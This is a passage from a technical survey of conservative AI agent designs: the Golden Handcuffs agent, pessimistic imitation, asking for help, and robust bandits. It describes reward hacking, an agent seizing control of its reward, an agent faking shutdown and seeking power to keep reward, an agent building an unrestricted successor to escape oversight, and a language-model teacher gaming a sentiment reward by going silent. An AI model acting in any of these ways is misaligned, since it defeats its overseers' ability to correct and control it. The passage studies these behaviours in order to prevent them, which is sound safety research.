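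Importance sampling, which engineers often use to estimate the risk of rare failures, could help here. The planner would draw disaster models, say, half the time, then scale down their contribution to match their true weight. A modest number of draws could be enough if something finds the relevant models, and the adversary that Cohen proposed for the earlier agent might find them. The planner would also need to know each model's approximate weight. An error of one bit in a model's length only doubles or halves its weight, which has about the same effect as doubling or halving L. An error of ten bits, which the usual complexity penalties on neural networks can't rule out, changes the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

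Networks that learn values from experience have another problem, because the true environment never gives −L and a network trained only on real rewards will learn that it never happens. The agent's caution comes entirely from its prior, so a designer would have to put it into the network some other way. Adding training tasks in which something new leads to −L might help, but it is again unclear how far the caution would generalise.

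A small L is much more practical. With L around 100, a few thousand simulations can detect the relevant probabilities, and the agent will avoid plans that a reasonable share of its models predict will be disastrous. This might prevent some reward hacking, much as β = 0.99 might for the 2020 agent. But with L this small, the theorem covers only events with $K(E)+C$ below 7 bits, which is too few to describe anything of interest.

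### Limits that Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge

Ebtekar and Cohen state that the agent isn't computable. No program can decide in general whether $V^* \le -1$, so even the rule for calling a mentor is uncomputable. They hope to adapt existing machine-learning methods, if neural networks approximate universal prediction well enough. They say that only experiments can show whether some value of L makes the agent both safe enough and capable enough for real tasks, and that theory is needed to predict whether good results will generalise.

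The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. If some simple event requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve, such as the first cure for a disease, the optimising policy will never cause it. More capable or more adventurous mentors could extend what the agent may do, but somebody would have to show that they are safe, perhaps by formal verification. The guarantee also assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event, which is harder to ensure than it sounds because a mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have left.

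Another problem is that the agent plans as if it would always stay in control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older idea for a shutdown button, in which the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. That agent has no reason to protect the button or disable it. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent otherwise, it may pretend to shut down when they press it. This leaves the agent open to losing reward, so it may try to remove the vulnerability by seeking power or persuading people. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own value estimate triggers the handover to the mentor, who can then redirect the agent or shut it down.

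The paper's discussion ends with the possibility that the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who takes over the original agent may then be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem covers building one if that event is simple enough to describe and no mentor has ever done it. But an agent that routinely writes software may build a successor through a series of familiar steps, and a description of exactly which programs count as unrestricted successors could be long.

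### Work since April 2026

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation of the agent or a detailed reply to the paper. The closest follow-up is the research programme of AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit that announced its launch in July 2026. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. In the announcement, the lab describes its work on making AI agents safer as heavily inspired by Cohen's research on conservative versions of AIXI, and says it wants to adapt such designs to agents based on language models. It says this will need somewhat new machine-learning science, and that success seems plausible only if superintelligence takes slightly longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. The lab says in a job advertisement that the new employee would help build its experimental research "essentially from scratch".

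One commenter on the announcement suggested starting with few resources by repeating the Monte Carlo AIXI experiments with a language model that proposes the possible actions and writes programs for the reward. The lab replied that it had basically the same idea and called it MC-AIXI-LLM. Such a system could test whether adding −L to the possible rewards makes an agent avoid new schemes, at least for small values of L.

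Another commenter doubted that practical AI systems become more like AIXI as they improve. AIXI maximises reward over its whole future, whereas developers use reward to train the behaviour they want, mostly in separate episodes after training on text. If the commenter is right, the Golden Handcuffs might have little effect on practical systems. The method works on an agent that weighs its future rewards by expected value, and a language model that has merely learned useful habits may not respond to a possible −L. Someone from the lab replied that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI.

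The safety theorem also depends on how a Bayesian with a universal prior reacts to things it has never seen. A post on Ebtekar's page on the LessWrong forum presents a mathematical result from Mikhail Mironov's summer 2026 research fellowship. The result concerns how Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, generalises from past observations when novel events occur.

In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a post from May 2026, Wyeth argues that caution about the unknown shouldn't be the final goal. Wyeth grants that pessimism about unexplored actions and situations can make limited agents safer, but thinks more should be possible, because people grow up to be nice without deferring to others all their lives. Wyeth also thinks training on rewards alone may not achieve that, because seizing control of the reward always remains a solution to the problem the agent was given.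 The Golden Handcuffs leave that solution in place but make the agent expect a disaster if it tries it, as long as no mentor has tried it.

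## Cautious learning in smaller problems: imitation, asking for help and bandits

The Golden Handcuffs agent still has to plan hundreds of steps ahead under a posterior over all computable environments. An agent with an easier task can skip much of this work. For example, an agent that only imitates a trusted person doesn't need world-models or a plan, because it only has to predict what the person would do next.

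### Imitation with the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a pessimistic imitator that learns from a demonstrator and has a posterior over demonstrator-models. The demonstrator and demonstrator-models correspond to the 2020 agent's mentor and mentor-models. At each step, the imitator gives every action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

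Suppose there are two actions and two leading models. The first model gives the actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.2, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20% of the time. If the first model is true, the second action happens with a total probability of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, slightly more than the 0.2 if the demonstrator always acted.

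As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the probability that the imitator takes an action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking it. If the imitator asks for help with probability $\theta$, the total probability that the action is taken is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability 0.

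To find the leading models, the imitator ranks all models by posterior weight. The $n$th model $\pi_n$ qualifies if

$$w(\pi_n \mid h_{<t}) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h_{<t})$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.15$, the second model qualifies because 0.2 is 22% of 0.9. The third doesn't, because 0.1 is only 10% of 1. At most $1/\alpha$ models can qualify, since the $n$th model never has more than $1/n$ of the total weight of the first $n$.

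### What imitation saves

An imitator does not need to plan ahead, and it can easily compute the minimum by comparing a few numbers for each action. By contrast, planning for the worst case over many steps can be NP-hard even with only two known models.

Keeping track of improbable models also takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. If that weight is 0.5 and the acceptable failure probability is 0.01, $\alpha$ can be 0.005, and the imitator never has to compare more than 200 models. Under the same assumptions, the 2020 agent had to include models with weights near $4 \times 10^{-18}$ in the 50-bit example. The imitator doesn't need a copy of the true model for every possible disaster, because it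 relies on the demonstrator to avoid disasters.

The imitator still has to compute the posterior, and the fast kernel in Cohen's thesis doesn't reduce that computation because it only fits curves. If the class contains every policy that a program can compute in linear time, the imitator is computable but far from practical. A true policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe would also require an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-303}$. The demonstrator can reduce this problem by acting alone at first, as the 2020 agent's mentor can, but this helps much less if the models differ only in rare situations.

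Cohen and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. The true policy has to be in the class, which is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator. The designers also have to estimate that policy's prior weight to choose $\alpha$, and no general method exists for this.

### How often the imitator asks

If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal A|$ actions, then

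$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \ \le\ \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

The theory of Bayesian prediction limits the total squared disagreement among the leading models on data that the imitator sees. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability $\theta_t$, and this third factor turns the square into a cube. The imitator may keep asking forever, though more and more rarely. For example, $\theta_t = 1/\sqrt t$ satisfies a bound of this kind, and the imitator would then ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

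The bound is very loose in the one example Cohen and colleagues simulated. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the demonstrator sends four yes-or-no requirements, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. For each client, each answer is "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ demonstrator-models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more probable under some other set of probabilities than under the correct one.

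Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. Each run had about 12,300 requests for a restaurant, so the demonstrator had to handle only 4% of them. With the $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ here, the right-hand side of the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The posterior was also unusually easy to compute, because the 12 probabilities are independent and 36 numbers describe the agent's beliefs about them.

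Another theorem limits the probability of any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. This bound is also numerically weak. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.005$, it keeps an event's probability below 1% over 1,000 steps only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-199{,}000}$. The theorem is mainly useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, since their probability stays at 0 as long as the true model is among the leading ones. Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, so even weak results without restarts were new.

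### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

An imitator isn't designed to outperform its demonstrator, so developers often take one as a starting point and train it further for reward. To prevent strange behaviour, they limit how far the new policy $\pi$ may move from the imitator $\beta$, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

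If the imitator gives a behaviour probability $p$, making that behaviour certain requires a budget of $\ln(1/p)$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A budget of 10 nats is therefore enough for any behaviour that the imitator would produce at least once in 22,000 times.

The limit works as intended if $\beta$ is the trusted person's actual policy, but an imitator only predicts that policy. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator is very accurate by this measure. A policy identical to the imitator, which takes the action 1% of the time, has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

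*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that this problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every demonstrator-model, the imitator's class contains a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event $E$ and afterwards pursues reward as effectively as it can. Like the copies in the precedent theorem, these variants keep their share of the posterior until $E$ happens. But whereas the copies make a pessimist avoid $E$, the variants let an optimiser wait for $E$ and then do almost anything.

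The loss in bits is at most about the extra length of the variant's program. The program has to describe the event and the reward function. It also needs a number used in the search for a good policy and a small fixed amount of code. If these additions take 50 bits, the loss is at most about 35 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. Over a million actions, that averages 0.000035 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation.

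More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Other measures of distance can be worse. If the designers limit total variation distance instead, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even when the imitation is perfect.

### The silent teacher

The paper also tests the idea on a language model, Mixtral. The model being trained plays a teacher talking with a student, and the original model plays the student. The teacher's reward is higher when a separate program rates the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens, and the teacher may move away from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

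With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program rated empty replies as neutral (0.5). The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and then needed almost none to continue it. It also used some to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent less consistently. In longer conversations, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although each budget had to cover more tokens.

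GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimised teacher each time.

| Comparison | How often GPT-3.5 preferred the less optimised teacher |
|---|---|
| Original model against 10 nats | 84.7% |
| Original model against 20 nats | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% |

The experiment shows that an optimiser can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The claim that fewer than 1 in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way is a plausible guess.

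### A pessimistic imitator as the starting point

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* proposes measuring the divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. When the true model is among the leading ones, the pessimistic imitator gives every action at most the probability that the trusted person takes it. A smaller $\beta(a)$ makes the divergence larger, so any policy that stays within the budget is also within the same budget of the trusted person. In the two-model example, always taking the second action adds $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$ nats of divergence per step. It would add only 1.20 if the imitator averaged the two models with equal weights. If the trusted person never takes some action, the pessimistic imitator gives it probability 0, and any policy that might take it exceeds every finite budget. The paper describes this as replacing the rule in its title with "Don’t do anything I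 mightn’t do".

This optimiser also has to be able to ask for help. In the example, the closest policy that always acts takes the two actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, with a divergence of 0.22 nats per step. Over a hundred steps, the total would exceed the silent teacher's larger budget before the policy had improved at all. If the policy may ask 20% of the time, as the imitator does, its divergence can be 0.

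The pessimistic imitator is intractable and how to approximate it is an open question, so no one has tested the proposal. The paper suggests that an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but expresses reluctance to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. It also notes that the method may rule out some superhuman performance along with the dangerous behaviour.

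### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent can avoid the posterior over programs if it can tell how similar two situations are. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe each state by $n$ numbers and assume that experience transfers between nearby states. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids an irreparable mistake, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that for any two states

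$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \ \le\ L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

If the agent does in $s$ what the mentor would do in $s'$, the added risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 mm.

The agent also sees the whole state and knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This class must have a finite VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The main version of the theorem requires that the probability distribution of the next state never be too concentrated in a small region. States need not recur, and mistakes may be permanent.

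An earlier paper in this line of work, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), points out that a mentor isn't enough by itself, because the agent needs a way to decide when to ask. In the 2026 algorithm, the agent does the following at each of $T$ steps:

1. It lets a list of candidate policies vote on an action, with more weight for those that have predicted the mentor well.
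2. It searches its record of unfamiliar states for the nearest one in which the mentor chose this action. If that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to the record.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action.
4. With probability $k/T$, it asks the mentor even in a familiar state, and it divides the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor by about 2.7.

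Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of unfamiliar states is then limited, because only about $\varepsilon^{-n}$ points can be that far apart in a bounded space. In familiar states the vote is wrong about $T/k$ times, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each error adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of an irreparable mistake. The total added risk is therefore about

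$$L\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{k} = L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows. An irreparable mistake can cost up to $T$ in reward, so the total loss compared with the mentor grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and so does the number of questions. Both become negligible per step in the long run. The comparison runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for making the best of it. Asymptotic optimality doesn't have this advantage.

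The algorithm doesn't need look-ahead, a minimum over models or a list of possible disasters, and it doesn't use the rewards it receives. But Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use. The list of candidates has to approximate every policy in the class, and it can contain on the order of $T^d$ policies. The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

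The number of questions is another obstacle. When one number describes the state, the agent asks at random on 3% of a million steps. When ten numbers describe it, the agent asks on 53% of them, and this share falls to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. To cover improbable disasters that nobody has thought of, the state would have to include the whole history, as with the offline methods, and the number of dimensions $n$ would then grow at every step. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, so that the agent has fewer states to ask about.

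They contrast their result with an earlier one from 2019 by Vanessa Kosoy, whose agent can eventually do better than its mentor. The mentor must take only safe actions and must sometimes take the best one. But Kosoy's method requires a finite number of states and a Bayesian posterior over a finite list of hypotheses.

### Pessimism when no model is true

All these guarantees assume that the truth is in the agent's class, which is especially doubtful when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider Alice and Bob, who play a game and each try to learn the other's strategy from a class of candidates. A strategy that does well against every candidate may not be in the class. If Bob uses a strategy outside Alice's class, she has no true model of him.

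Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, handles this with hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. A simple hypothesis can therefore be true of a world too complicated for the agent to model completely. A hypothesis may fix some probabilities and leave others open, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

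Kosoy distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from Cohen and Hutter's pessimism. Their agent is pessimistic to avoid traps, and their theorems assume that one of its models is true. Infra-Bayesianism is pessimistic because the agent's complete models may all be false, a problem largely separate from traps. Cohen has replied that the two rules for choosing actions are still similar, whatever the theorems assume. Kosoy agrees that both use a maximum over minimums and that there might be a way to merge them.

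### Robust bandits

A robust bandit applies this idea to a problem without states. In each round, the learner picks an arm $x$, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome $y$ and receives a reward that depends on $x$ and $y$. The learner doesn't know the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak measure the learner's regret against $V^*$, the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices could guarantee per round. The learner can earn more than $V^*$ if the adversary doesn't always pick the worst distribution allowed.

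Suppose an arm is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the average outcome is a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in a disc of radius 1. Under the true hypothesis, $y_1 = 0.6x$, and an adversary can choose any $y_2$ that keeps the point in the disc. The reward is $y_1 + y_2/2$. If the learner picks $x = 1$, then $y_1$ is 0.6 and the lowest $y_2$ the adversary can choose is −0.8, so the guaranteed reward is 0.2. If the learner picks $x = 0$, then $y_2$ can be −1 and the guaranteed reward is −0.5. The learner has to learn the coefficient 0.6 from the outcomes.

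Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in $T$ and in the length $|\phi|$ of the problem's description, and its regret is at most

$$\mathrm{poly}(|\phi|)\; T^{1-\alpha}$$

for some fixed $\alpha > 0$ (unrelated to the imitator's $\alpha$). Requiring only that the average regret go to zero would be too weak. A learner could then play arbitrarily for $2^n$ rounds, after which a computation of $2^n$ steps would count as polynomial in $T$.

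They found an efficient learner for problems like the disc example in any number of dimensions. The arms and the outcomes must each fill a ball, the reward must be linear, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The solutions of these equations must also reach inside the outcome ball, not just touch its edge. The regret then grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Kosoy and Pathak first obtained $T^{2/3}$, and GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt T$.

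The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less. It plays the highest-scoring arm until the average outcome lies too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid. It does this only about $\log T$ times. To choose an arm, the learner maximises a minimum. The minimum is a convex problem that can be rewritten as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation problem that a known algorithm solves in polynomial time.

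This learner is pessimistic about what the adversary will do within a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It gives little weight to bad outcomes unlike those it has seen, and corrects itself when they occur. This optimism could be fatal in an environment with traps, but in a bandit it only loses some reward in a few rounds. Robust bandit learners don't need to track improbable disasters because no disaster in a bandit is permanent.

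### Where robust bandits become hard

Small changes to the problem make an efficient learner unlikely. In the next table, a simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions, and a polytope is any shape with flat sides. "No" means that an efficient randomised learner would imply a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, and that an efficient deterministic learner would imply P = NP.

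| Change to the tractable case | Efficient learner? | Hard problem used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Arms fill a simplex | Yes | – |
| Arms fill a polytope, such as a cube | No | Max-Cut |
| Outcomes fill a simplex | No | Max-Cut |
| The outcome's coefficients in the equations depend on the arm | No | Clique |

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the proof for the cube, each point corresponds to one coordinate of the arm, a number between −1 and 1. The hypothesis makes one part of the outcome proportional to the differences between the coordinates of linked points. The adversary controls another part, which is the reward. Larger differences leave the adversary less room inside the ball, as $y_1$ did in the disc. The best arm therefore sets every coordinate to −1 or 1 and gives opposite signs to as many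 linked pairs as possible, so finding it solves Max-Cut. A cube in $n$ dimensions has only $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners. A simplex in $n$ dimensions has only $n+1$ corners, so the learner can treat them as a short list of arms.

In all three hard cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Learning is then at least as hard, because one could find the best arm by simulating a good learner against that hypothesis. But learning can also be hard when the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy to find. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which both the arms and the hypotheses are groups of $k$ points, and the best arm for a known group is the group itself. The adversary can show the learner the same network in every round, which is consistent with any group whose points are all linked to each other. A learner with low regret would have to find such a group, and so solve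 the Clique problem.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved regret bounds for a broader framework that includes reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, but they did not consider computation time. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether an efficient learner exists for this framework.
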